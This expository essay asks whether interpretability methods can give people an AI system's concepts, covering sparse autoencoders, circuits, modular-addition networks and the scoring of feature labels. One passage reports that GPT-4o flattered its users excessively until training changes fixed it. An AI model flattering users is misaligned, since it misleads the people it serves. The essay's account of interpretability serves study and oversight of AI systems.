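# Can Interpretability Give Humans an AI System's Concepts?

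## What interpretability explains, and three things a person might learn from it

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what an AI system is doing in terms a person can understand. It is needed because engineers choose a training procedure and supply data, but do not write down the steps by which the finished system completes a sentence or reads a scan. Neural networks "aren't built; they're grown", as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) put it in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers can read every number in a network, rerun any of its computations exactly and alter any part of it, and still not know how it works.

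### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The input, such as a sentence or a patient's record, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its list by a table of numbers called weights, applies a simple non-linear step, and passes the result to the next layer. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed. Activations are the numbers that the layers compute for a particular input, so they differ from one input to the next.

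In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) compares AI systems with people. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France still believes it while asleep. The counterpart of a standing belief like this would be in the weights, and that of a judgement the person is making now would be in the activations.

Each position in a layer's list of activations is a neuron, and early interpreters hoped to read networks one neuron at a time. Sometimes this works. Often, though, a single neuron responds strongly to several things that seem to a human to have nothing to do with one another. So researchers turned to combinations. A layer with 256 neurons gives 256 numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space of 256 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed recipe (a lot of neuron 3, a little of neuron 90, minus some of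 neuron 112). On the linear representation hypothesis, the activations $h$ for an input are roughly a weighted sum of such directions,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is a direction and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly it is present. A companion idea, superposition, is that a network packs in far more directions than it has neurons by letting them overlap slightly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat both as working hypotheses. They regard the linear picture as a useful approximation, and they list representations that it does not fit.

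A feature is a pattern in a network's activations, often a direction, that interpreters treat as one unit of representation. People may not have a word for it. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that appears in different contexts, and they add that it "need not admit a natural human description". They also observe that most research has focused on concepts people readily understand.

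### How interpreters find features and test them

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that the interpreter trains on a network's activations. To find out whether a layer carries information about the number of a sentence's subject, for example, she collects sentences she has already labeled singular or plural, records the activations for each, trains the probe to predict the label, and tests it on new sentences. If it does well, the information is there. Chalmers describes a study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and then used probes to work out, from the activations alone, which squares held which pieces. The interpreter can only probe for something she already has a label for, and the network may never use the information a probe extracts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore separates the claim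 that a feature has become readable in the activations from the claim that later computation uses it.

Sparse autoencoders remove the need for labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to copy the activations of the first. Its encoder turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$, its decoder $D$ rebuilds the activations from that list, and training keeps down the sum

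$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

whose first term measures the copying error and whose second penalises large or numerous entries in $z$. Since only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to specialise, and each becomes a candidate feature. Chalmers gives figures for an autoencoder that researchers attached to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. It had 34 million entries, of which about 100 were active at any moment, and one of them responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. The method works outside language too. Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026), in *TRAIL-UKB*, applied it to a model that they had trained on the diagnosis histories of 502,383 people, expanding 256 activations into 4,096 candidate features at each of the model's two layers. What the autoencoder supplies is a direction and a list of inputs that activate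 it. A person, or another model, still has to say what the feature stands for, and can get it wrong.

Features describe what is present at some point in a network, while a circuit describes how the pieces work together to produce a behaviour. Formally, a circuit is a part of the network's computational graph, in which the nodes are components or features and the edges are the flow of information between them. One well-studied circuit in language models consists of two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. The first marks each word with the word that came before it. The second uses those marks to find where the current word occurred earlier and copies what followed, so the model can continue a pattern that has appeared only once. Such circuits are about as close as the field comes to a step-by-step account, though Barez and colleagues warn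 that a circuit may capture only part of the computation behind a behaviour.

These methods only observe the network. In an intervention, the interpreter changes activations partway through a computation and observes the effects downstream. When researchers amplified the bridge feature in Claude, the model talked about the Golden Gate Bridge obsessively. When Li and colleagues altered the Othello network's activations so that the probe's output for a square changed from black to white, the network made moves consistent with the altered board. Researchers can also edit the input and see how a feature responds. Antal and colleagues did both. They added or deleted gastritis diagnoses around a record of acid reflux to see whether a particular feature still fired, and they pushed activations along feature directions to see how the model's predictions changed.

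Even a successful intervention shows only what the edit causes, and it takes further evidence to show that the unedited network works the same way. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, discusses a counterexample in which the edited direction combines a component that correlates with the concept but has no connection to the output and another that affects the output but is normally inactive. Copying activations along that direction from one run into another changes the answer through a pathway the network was not using before. Conversely, removing a feature the network does rely on can have no effect because a second pathway does the same job.

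### What it takes for an activation pattern to represent something

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside a network and for something in the world. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher of mind, collects examples from one influential paper on image classifiers. One passage in that paper states that features "are connected by weights", which can only be true of something inside the network. Another mentions "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs.

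Philosophers distinguish these as vehicle and content. The vehicle is the internal state that represents something, and the content is what it represents. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the sense defined above, a feature is a vehicle. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that this distinction separates two lines of research that the single word conflates: which contents models learn to represent, and which parts of the network carry them. An interpreter could know exactly which direction in which layer she is studying without knowing what it represents.

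Only some internal states have content in this sense. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt these conditions in a slightly different form.

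A probe tests whether activations $h$ contain information about a property $Z$. The information they share is $I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$, the uncertainty about $Z$ before one knows $h$ minus the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss can't be lower than that remaining uncertainty, so a low enough expected loss guarantees that the shared information is above some threshold.

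Testing whether a model uses information about a property requires reducing that information, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether performance drops. Leaving everything else unchanged is hard because the same activations carry information about many properties. An edit meant to reduce information about whether a noun is singular might also reduce information about the sentence's grammatical structure, and a drop in performance would then be little evidence that the model uses either one.

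Harding imagines a language model that wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A natural explanation is that the model has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some internal state can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun. To test this, the interpreter changes the activations so they carry the wrong label and checks whether the rest of the system behaves as if the label were right.

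Two examples in *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) suggest why representation should require more than information. On the most permissive view, a person's heart rate represents their excitement because the two vary together. The second example is a person wearing glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches left for an object on the right. Their visual states carry as much information as anyone else's, so information alone cannot explain the mistake as a misrepresentation.

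Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory, without claiming that they are individually necessary or jointly sufficient. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition and argues that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about what a model represents less general.

### Interpreting concepts and interpreting beliefs

Chalmers divides interpretability by what the interpreter wants to understand. Behavioural interpretability studies a system's inputs and outputs, while mechanistic interpretability studies what happens in between. Some mechanistic work is algorithmic, such as research on circuits, and some is representational. Representational work divides into conceptual interpretability, which studies the concepts a system uses, such as *cat* or *election*, and propositional interpretability, which studies its attitudes to whole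 propositions, the counterparts of human beliefs and desires.

He argues for the second on the grounds that knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to know what it is doing. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition is not enough either. A system that represents members of some group being refused loans may have this as a belief about the world or as a goal, and it would act very differently in each case. He thinks sparse autoencoders are much better at finding concepts than at finding propositions or attitudes.

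Whether humans can acquire a machine's concepts is a question on the conceptual side of this divide, but the other side depends on the answer. On one standard view, which Chalmers mentions, propositions are made of concepts. If so, an interpreter who lacks a concept cannot fully state a belief that contains it. Chalmers raises a similar problem for perception, whose contents may be richer than language. He suggests either using special tools to convey them, such as giving the interpreter the experience of redness, or settling for a thinner description, such as a mathematical one. The thinner description might leave something out, much as an interpreter's account of a belief might if the interpreter lacks one of its concepts.

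### The hospital example

In a hypothetical case, a hospital trains a model on patient records to predict which patients will become seriously ill. An interpreter applies a sparse autoencoder to the model and finds a feature that fires on 40 of 1,000 records. She shows those 40 records to the hospital's doctors, who find no existing diagnosis that covers them.

Real research comes fairly close to this. Older tools for health-record models can be used to answer "which inputs mattered" but not "what concepts has the model learned", according to *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), and several groups have now tried to identify those concepts. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) extracted 4,285 features from models of abdominal scans, radiology reports and laboratory values, and found that 397 were associated with a higher risk of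 later disease. Radiologists had not consistently documented nearly half of the imaging features in that group. This falls short of the invented case, since a radiologist may have a concept of something and not write it down. Some features may also reflect how clinics record data rather than anything about patients' health, as did some of the 7,712 that Antal and colleagues catalogued. Suppose the interpreter has ruled that out.

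Harding's conditions apply to the hospital feature, though not neatly. The interpreter cannot train a probe in the ordinary way, because that requires labels and nobody has them for these patients. She can test whether the model uses the feature by suppressing it and checking whether the predictions get worse. Misrepresentation is harder to establish, because if belonging to the group just means that the feature fires, it can never fire wrongly. The feature's tie to a task helps here, though it may limit generality, because a wrong prediction gives at least some basis for saying that the feature fired wrongly. For example, a mistyped laboratory value might set off the feature for a healthy patient, and the model would then treat that patient like the 40 and make a wrong prediction.

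An interpreter might learn three things about a feature. She may gain a physical understanding of how the network realises it: which direction in which layer it is, which weights produce it and which weights read from it. She may gain a functional understanding of what it does: which entries in a patient's record raise or lower it, how it shifts the predicted risk, and how it interacts with other features. Or she may come to see patients as the model sorts them, so that she can recognise a new patient of the same kind without consulting the model. She can also wonder what causes the condition and whether a colleague's patient has it. She would then have a grasp of the concept, though philosophers dispute what having a concept requires.

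We can easily imagine her having the physical and functional knowledge without grasping the concept. She has the full list of weights and a table of everything that moves the feature, and with a computer and an afternoon she can work out whether patient 1,001 belongs. Yet when she looks at the 40 records side by side, she sees 40 people with nothing in common. But this case may seem plausible only because her knowledge is incomplete or too slow to use, and someone who really knew what the feature does might thereby have the concept. The central question is whether knowing how a network realises a feature and what the feature does, however thoroughly, gives a person a grasp of the concept the network uses.

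## Physical and functional understanding of a network

The distinction between physical and functional understanding is older than interpretability. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels at which one can study a machine that processes information. The computational level concerns what problem the machine solves and why. A shop till, for example, adds prices to find what the customer owes. The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents information and what steps it goes through. The till might store prices as decimal digits and add them from the right with carries. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out these steps, such as toothed wheels or transistors.

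The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance towards a chess computer predicts its next move from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the circuits and assumes that the program will do what its programmers designed it to do. Someone who takes the intentional stance ignores the program as well and treats the computer as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. They work out the best move and expect the computer to make it. People ordinarily predict one another's behavior this way.

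Physical understanding of a network belongs to Marr's implementation level and Dennett's physical stance. The word "physical" is a little loose, since weights are numbers that many kinds of chip can process, but they play the same role in the explanation as the wheels of a mechanical till. Functional understanding belongs mainly to the algorithmic level and the design stance, although nobody designed the steps a trained network follows, so the interpreter has to discover them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them at the implementation level, and think people already know essentially everything about that level.

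### Knowing every part of a system

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a woman called Lucie whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the whole network, ten layers of 128 neurons with about 150,000 weighted connections, and lets her watch it calculate her score. She points to a neuron in the middle whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that number means. The bank can't tell her. Lucie has all the information at the implementation level, but she still doesn't know whether her low income or her late card payments counted against her.

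Understanding may involve compression, which would explain what she lacks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt an account on which a person understands a set of observations when they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. A network's weights describe it exactly, but to an interpreter they are more like the table than the equation. A short description is not enough, though, since a zip file of the weights would be no easier to understand.

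Philosophers and neuroscientists have long argued whether unlimited access to a brain would be enough to explain thought. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) observe that researchers now have this kind of access to artificial networks. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried something similar on a machine that engineers already understood, so that they could check the answers.

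Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game system. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and their connections, and written a simulator accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They recorded the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and analysed the recordings with standard methods from neuroscience.

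The methods found plenty of structure. When the researchers removed transistors one at a time, 1,565 removals made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Some removals stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but the transistors involved were not specific to that game, because they belong to simple components such as adders, which any program might use. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of those examined had any direct role in setting it. An analysis of how regions of the chip influenced one another got some connections right and missed others. Another method picked out signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, which are real parts of how it works.

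An engineering student learns that the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses an arithmetic unit to carry it out on numbers held in registers. The student also learns how transistors form logic gates and gates form an adder. None of the analyses came close to recovering this account, even with complete data.

The study tests particular methods, which Jonas and Kording say they used naively. They simulated only the start-up of each game, and they concede that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. The wiring diagram was also useful, since nobody could have built the simulator without it. But the study shows how easily someone with perfect physical knowledge can mistake a side effect for a function. Interpretability researchers face the same risk, because they also delete parts of a network and look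 for what makes a unit respond.

### How a small network adds numbers

Interpreters sometimes recover an algorithm from a network's weights. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small network adds numbers modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a clock, except that the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 plus 20 is 7.

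The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it got those pairs right and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

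According to their account, the network begins by placing each input on a circle. For a number $a$ it computes

$$\cos(w_k a), \quad \sin(w_k a), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

where $k$ is a frequency that fixes how far around the circle each step of 1 goes. With $k = 14$, adding 1 means turning about 45 degrees. Whatever the frequency, 113 steps lead back to the starting point, and this is what makes the circle useful for clock arithmetic. The network relies on five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

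Next, the attention heads and neurons combine the positions of $a$ and $b$ into the position of their sum. If $x$ stands for the angle $w_k a$ and $y$ for the angle $w_k b$, they do this with the school rules for adding angles:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

Finally, the network gives each candidate answer $c$ from 0 to 112 a score,

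$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight on each frequency. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, so every term peaks together when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113. For 100 plus 20 that happens at $c = 7$.

A calculation that used only one frequency would be fragile. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 where the right answer scores 1, because eight steps at that frequency make almost exactly one full turn. The other frequencies give that answer varying scores, so if all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

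Several parts of the network provide evidence for this account. The table that turns inputs into activations contains significant waves at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network make significant use of five of them. The weights leading from the neurons to the scores reduce almost entirely to ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues measured the activations along those directions, the angle-addition formulas accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation. They also fitted simple trigonometric formulas to individual neurons, and the fit was close for 433 of the 512.

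They then replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with the values from the formulas, which had no effect on accuracy. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the output increased the error markedly, while removing everything except the five key frequencies reduced the error by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output made the network do worse than random guessing.

Nanda and colleagues also measured how much the network depended on the five frequencies during training. They found that the mechanism began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data, thousands of passes before the network's accuracy jumped. The jump came as the network shed what it had memorised. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) rightly uses the case to show that interpretability can explain how a network acquires an algorithm, as well as how it computes.

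### Matching the steps as well as the answers

A two-line program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder would give the same answers as the trained network on practically every pair, but it would not explain well how the network gets them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a program behaviourally faithful because its outputs match the network's. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts also match the network's activations, layer by layer. This is why it matters that Nanda and colleagues checked the inputs, the neurons and the output weights separately.

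Geiger and colleagues set out a stricter test using interventions. Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm that it supposedly implements. One needs a translation $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a translation $\omega$ from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that for every intervention $i$ under consideration

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

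An interpreter can change the network, run it and translate the outcome, or she can translate the change first and run the algorithm with it. Both should give the same result. One of their examples is a small network that compares two pairs of inputs and checks whether both pairs match or both differ. The state "the first pair matches" corresponds to two hidden neurons having equal values. If the interpreter sets those neurons equal, the network should behave as the algorithm does when its first comparison is set to "match". How much this test shows depends on which translations one allows, because with a loose enough translation one can find an algorithm almost anywhere.

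Other researchers soon questioned how far the account of modular addition carries over to similar networks. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the angle-adding procedure the Clock and reported a different one, the Pizza, in networks with simplified attention. These networks were adding modulo 59. They also place inputs on circles, but they then average the two positions, which gives a point inside the circle. For any given sum, the averages fall on a line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which slice of the circle the point lies in. The score for each frequency becomes

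$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor shrinks when $a$ and $b$ are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre, where the slices meet. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in such a network, this formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. They also found more complicated procedures, including some that did not use circles.

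Later work has partly reversed this picture. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each frequency in the network favours a group of candidate answers, and the correct answer is the one in every group. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza, and found nearly identical arrangements of activations in both. They conclude that the Clock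 is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Researchers disagree about how the networks get from the circle to the answer. Part of the disagreement is about how much detail belongs to an algorithm, since two procedures that differ in one description can be the same in a more abstract one. Even so, the disagreement persists for some of the most closely studied networks, where researchers have access to every weight.

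The interpreters also already knew most of the concepts they found. Sines, cosines and the rules for adding angles are centuries old. Nanda and colleagues found the pattern using a Fourier transform, a standard way of breaking data down into waves, and someone who didn't know about waves could have seen only numbers in the same weights. The Pizza was a new procedure, but Zhong and colleagues could describe it with averages and absolute values. The nearest thing to a new concept is the "approximate coset", a group of numbers that a neuron treats as similar although they aren't strictly equivalent. McCracken and colleagues made it by loosening an existing idea from group theory. So this work shows that people can recognise a concept in a network if they already have it or can easily build it. Learning a concept they lack from a network would be a harder test.

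### How much circuit methods explain in a language model

A common approach for language models is circuit tracing, which focuses on the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one position in the text at a time. Researchers train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce an MLP's output from its input while using only a few features at once. They then replace the MLPs with transcoders and calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the model's next word. The result is a graph of the computation for one input.

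*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well transcoders can replace the MLPs in Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers that is far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The best transcoder used 360 active features for each word or word fragment and left 27% of the variation in the MLPs' outputs unexplained, compared with 32% for an older training method. The middle layers were the hardest to reproduce. A version that gave each layer the same number of features left more than 40% unexplained in several of them, and the new method improved those layers by less than two percentage points.

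These figures measure how well a set of features reproduces certain numbers, so a figure of 73% does not mean that researchers understand 73% of the model. They still have to work out what the features do and whether a human label captures what each one represents. The missing part may also matter more than its size suggests. In the modular addition network, removing what the formula left out improved performance, but in circuit tracing, researchers have to add the errors back in for the replacement model to behave like the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the corrected model matches the original only on the input being studied, because the errors are different for every input. The method also removes the nonlinear steps in attention and normalisation, so the graph leaves out how the model selects which earlier words to use.

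The graphs are large even for a single input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* kept the 7,500 most influential features and then pruned the graph further to make it readable. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an earlier attempt on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components behind one task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. The article also reports that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Circuit methods can explain in detail some of what a language model does on a chosen input, but that explanation is much less general than the account of modular addition.

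### Whether safety requires understanding the whole system

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that people need a general account of how an AI system works if they are to use it safely where mistakes have serious consequences. Nobody can test a system on every input it might receive. Tools that explain single decisions, for example by highlighting the part of an image that mattered most, don't show how the system will behave in a new situation. Kästner and Crook argue that it would help to know how the system's parts work together as a whole. They compare the task to biology, in which researchers combine many methods over a long period to work out how an organism functions.

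Their best example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this, and highlighting the label shows that it mattered but not why. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing about these neurons makes it easy to explain the mistake and to anticipate others like it.

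But the CLIP case shows the value of understanding one part of a system, and so does their other main example, a circuit for detecting curves in an image classifier. Developers have also dealt with serious problems without this kind of knowledge. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), a defence of the field, discusses the extreme flattery that users met in OpenAI's GPT-4o. People noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or solve the problem. Potts would rely on adversarial testing for near-term decisions about risk, and would invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. This seems more defensible than the claim that safety already depends on understanding the whole system.

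Such an understanding may also be impossible for anyone to have. AI Frontiers compares an advanced model's weights, which take up terabytes, with a paragraph-long explanation of less than a kilobyte. If the paragraph captured what the model does, engineers could presumably build a vastly smaller model that did the same. A summary would have to leave things out, including the unusual cases for which no simple rule works, and those are often the cases where a system does harm.

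Kästner and Crook reply that interpreters look for patterns, and that a pattern can cover many parameters and recur in many places. The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its discoverers could describe it in a few sentences. Simple edge detectors combine into detectors for lines and slight curves, and these combine into detectors for full curves. One of the discoverers used this description to set the weights of a new network by hand, and the new network responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook add that software could take over some of the work, and that a fairly abstract description is sometimes enough. An explanation also doesn't have to fit in one person's head all at once. Engineers understand the MOS 6502 without thinking about all 3,510 of its transistors together, because they can move between levels and look up the details.

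A weaker form of the objection still holds. People may have succeeded with clock arithmetic and curves because these have short descriptions. Much of what a language model has learned could be closer to a huge collection of exceptions, and the hope that people can understand that part rests on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle of explanatory optimism. Saying that an abstract description is sometimes enough also gives up some of what Kästner and Crook set out to defend, because a description that omits the exceptions doesn't cover the whole system.

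Cappelen and Dever point out that people have always explained and justified their own and other people's actions without knowing anything about the internal structure of the brain. They infer that explaining an AI system doesn't require knowledge of its internal structure, and they find it very tempting to conclude that such knowledge is irrelevant.

This argument works better for Lucie than for an engineer. Lucie wants a reason that would justify refusing her a mortgage, and people give one another such reasons all the time. An engineer deciding whether a network should drive a car needs to know how it will behave on roads it has never encountered. Reasons help with that only if the network sorts the world roughly as people do. Cappelen and Dever describe image classifiers that go wrong because of a few pieces of coloured tape, or a layer of pixels too faint for a person to notice. A network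 that seems to detect stop signs may be responding to some complicated property that happened to coincide with stop signs in its training data. Cappelen and Dever raise this problem against a rival theory, but it also weakens their own comparison with people. Even with people, knowledge of the brain can be unnecessary in ordinary cases but needed when something goes wrong, which is why doctors examine the brain when someone's behaviour stops making sense after a stroke.

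Cappelen and Dever make a stronger case about content. They argue that a network's output is about creditworthiness because of how people trained the network and what they use it for. With different training data, the same initial program could have become a classifier of political affiliation. If they are right, an interpreter who correctly described every step of a circuit would still need to examine the network's history and environment to know what its states represent.

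### What functional understanding allows people to do

An interpreter can use functional understanding before settling such questions. Knowing about the neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and words lets her predict a type of mistake. Knowing the five frequencies let Nanda and colleagues follow a change during training that accuracy did not reveal, and predict which deletions would ruin the network and which would leave it unharmed. Potts also gives examples of better engineering. The discovery of the two-part copying circuit in language models led to better designs for another family of networks, and work on causal abstraction improved methods for steering models.

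People can sometimes control a network without knowing its circuits. AI Frontiers favours representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns spread across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them, and reports that this has made models more honest and harder to attack. Researchers using this method learn something about what a pattern does but little about how the network computes it. That is enough for some purposes, but it leaves them with less information when the pattern behaves unexpectedly. Even a full circuit diagram wouldn't predict everything that matters. Kästner and Crook accept that interpretability can't forecast all the effects of a system once people are using it.

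In the hospital example, the interpreter could use functional understanding immediately. She could predict how correcting a laboratory value would change a patient's risk score. If she found that the feature also fired on a billing code from one clinic, she could suppress that connection and check whether the model's predictions improved. She could have software alert a doctor whenever the feature fired, which might save lives. She could do all of this by referring to the feature by its number, without being able to pick out a single patient of that kind herself.

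## Whether a human label captures what a feature represents

An interpreter can refer to a feature by its number, but to tell a doctor what the feature has detected, she needs a label, a short description in words of what the feature responds to. Labels usually come from reading the inputs on which the feature is most active and writing down what they have in common. A network can have millions of features, so researchers now leave most of this reading to language models.

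### How features get labels and scores

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) was the first paper to use a language model to label neurons on a large scale. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2, an older model, and proposed a label describing what the neuron responded to. It then used only that label to predict how active the neuron would be on each word of a set of passages. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI labelled all 307,200 neurons this way. Most labels scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

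Predicting activations word by word takes a lot of compute, so later tests often use a simpler task. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model labels a neuron by describing the passages that activate it most strongly, then uses the label to sort 20 new passages, 10 that activate the neuron and 10 that don't. The model sorted 87% of the passages correctly for a network designed to keep most neurons inactive, compared with 57% for an ordinary network and 50% for guessing. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model instead writes some texts that should activate the feature if its label is right and others that shouldn't. The label's score is the difference in the feature's activation between the two sets of texts.

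In the hospital example, the feature activates on 40 of 1,000 records. Suppose a language model labels it "elderly kidney patients", and this label fits 50 records, 30 of which are among the 40. Precision is the share of records fitting the label that activate the feature, here 30 of 50. Recall is the share of records activating the feature that fit the label, here 30 of 40. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

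$$\text{precision} = \frac{30}{50} = 0.60 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{30}{40} = 0.75$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

The label covers 20 patients whose records don't activate the feature and misses 10 whose records do. But the ten records that activate it most strongly may all belong to elderly kidney patients, and a doctor who saw only those records would probably accept the label.

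Some scores would hide the problem too. The label is right about 970 of the 1,000 records, but a label that applied to no one would be right about roughly 960. On a test with 10 active and 10 silent records drawn at random, the label would score about 86%, because it is right about three quarters of the active records and nearly all of the silent ones. A label can therefore get that score while being wrong about two in five of the patients it covers.

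*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 methods of scoring labels. The study took correct labels and made them too narrow, by randomly removing half the cases they covered, or too broad, by adding extra cases. A sound method should lower the score after either change, but only five of the 18 did, including F1 and correlation. Perhaps the most common test, asking people whether a label fits the top examples, amounts to measuring only recall, so the label "animal" gets a perfect score for a neuron that fires only on dogs and cats.

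### How far labels miss

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) measured both kinds of error in OpenAI's best labels. The researchers chose 300 neurons at random from those whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each one, a language model wrote sentences about things the label covered, to find cases where the neuron did not activate. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

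OpenAI's score could easily miss such errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the five random passages mentions 2001. If 1% of passages mention it, the chance of catching the mistake is about 5%. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that labels scored significantly lower on random passages alone than on a mixture that included those with the strongest activations.

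A label can also depend on which texts the labeller used. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied neurons in BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 activated most strongly on those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it activated most strongly on those that began with a date and described historical events, and in novels, on those that described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

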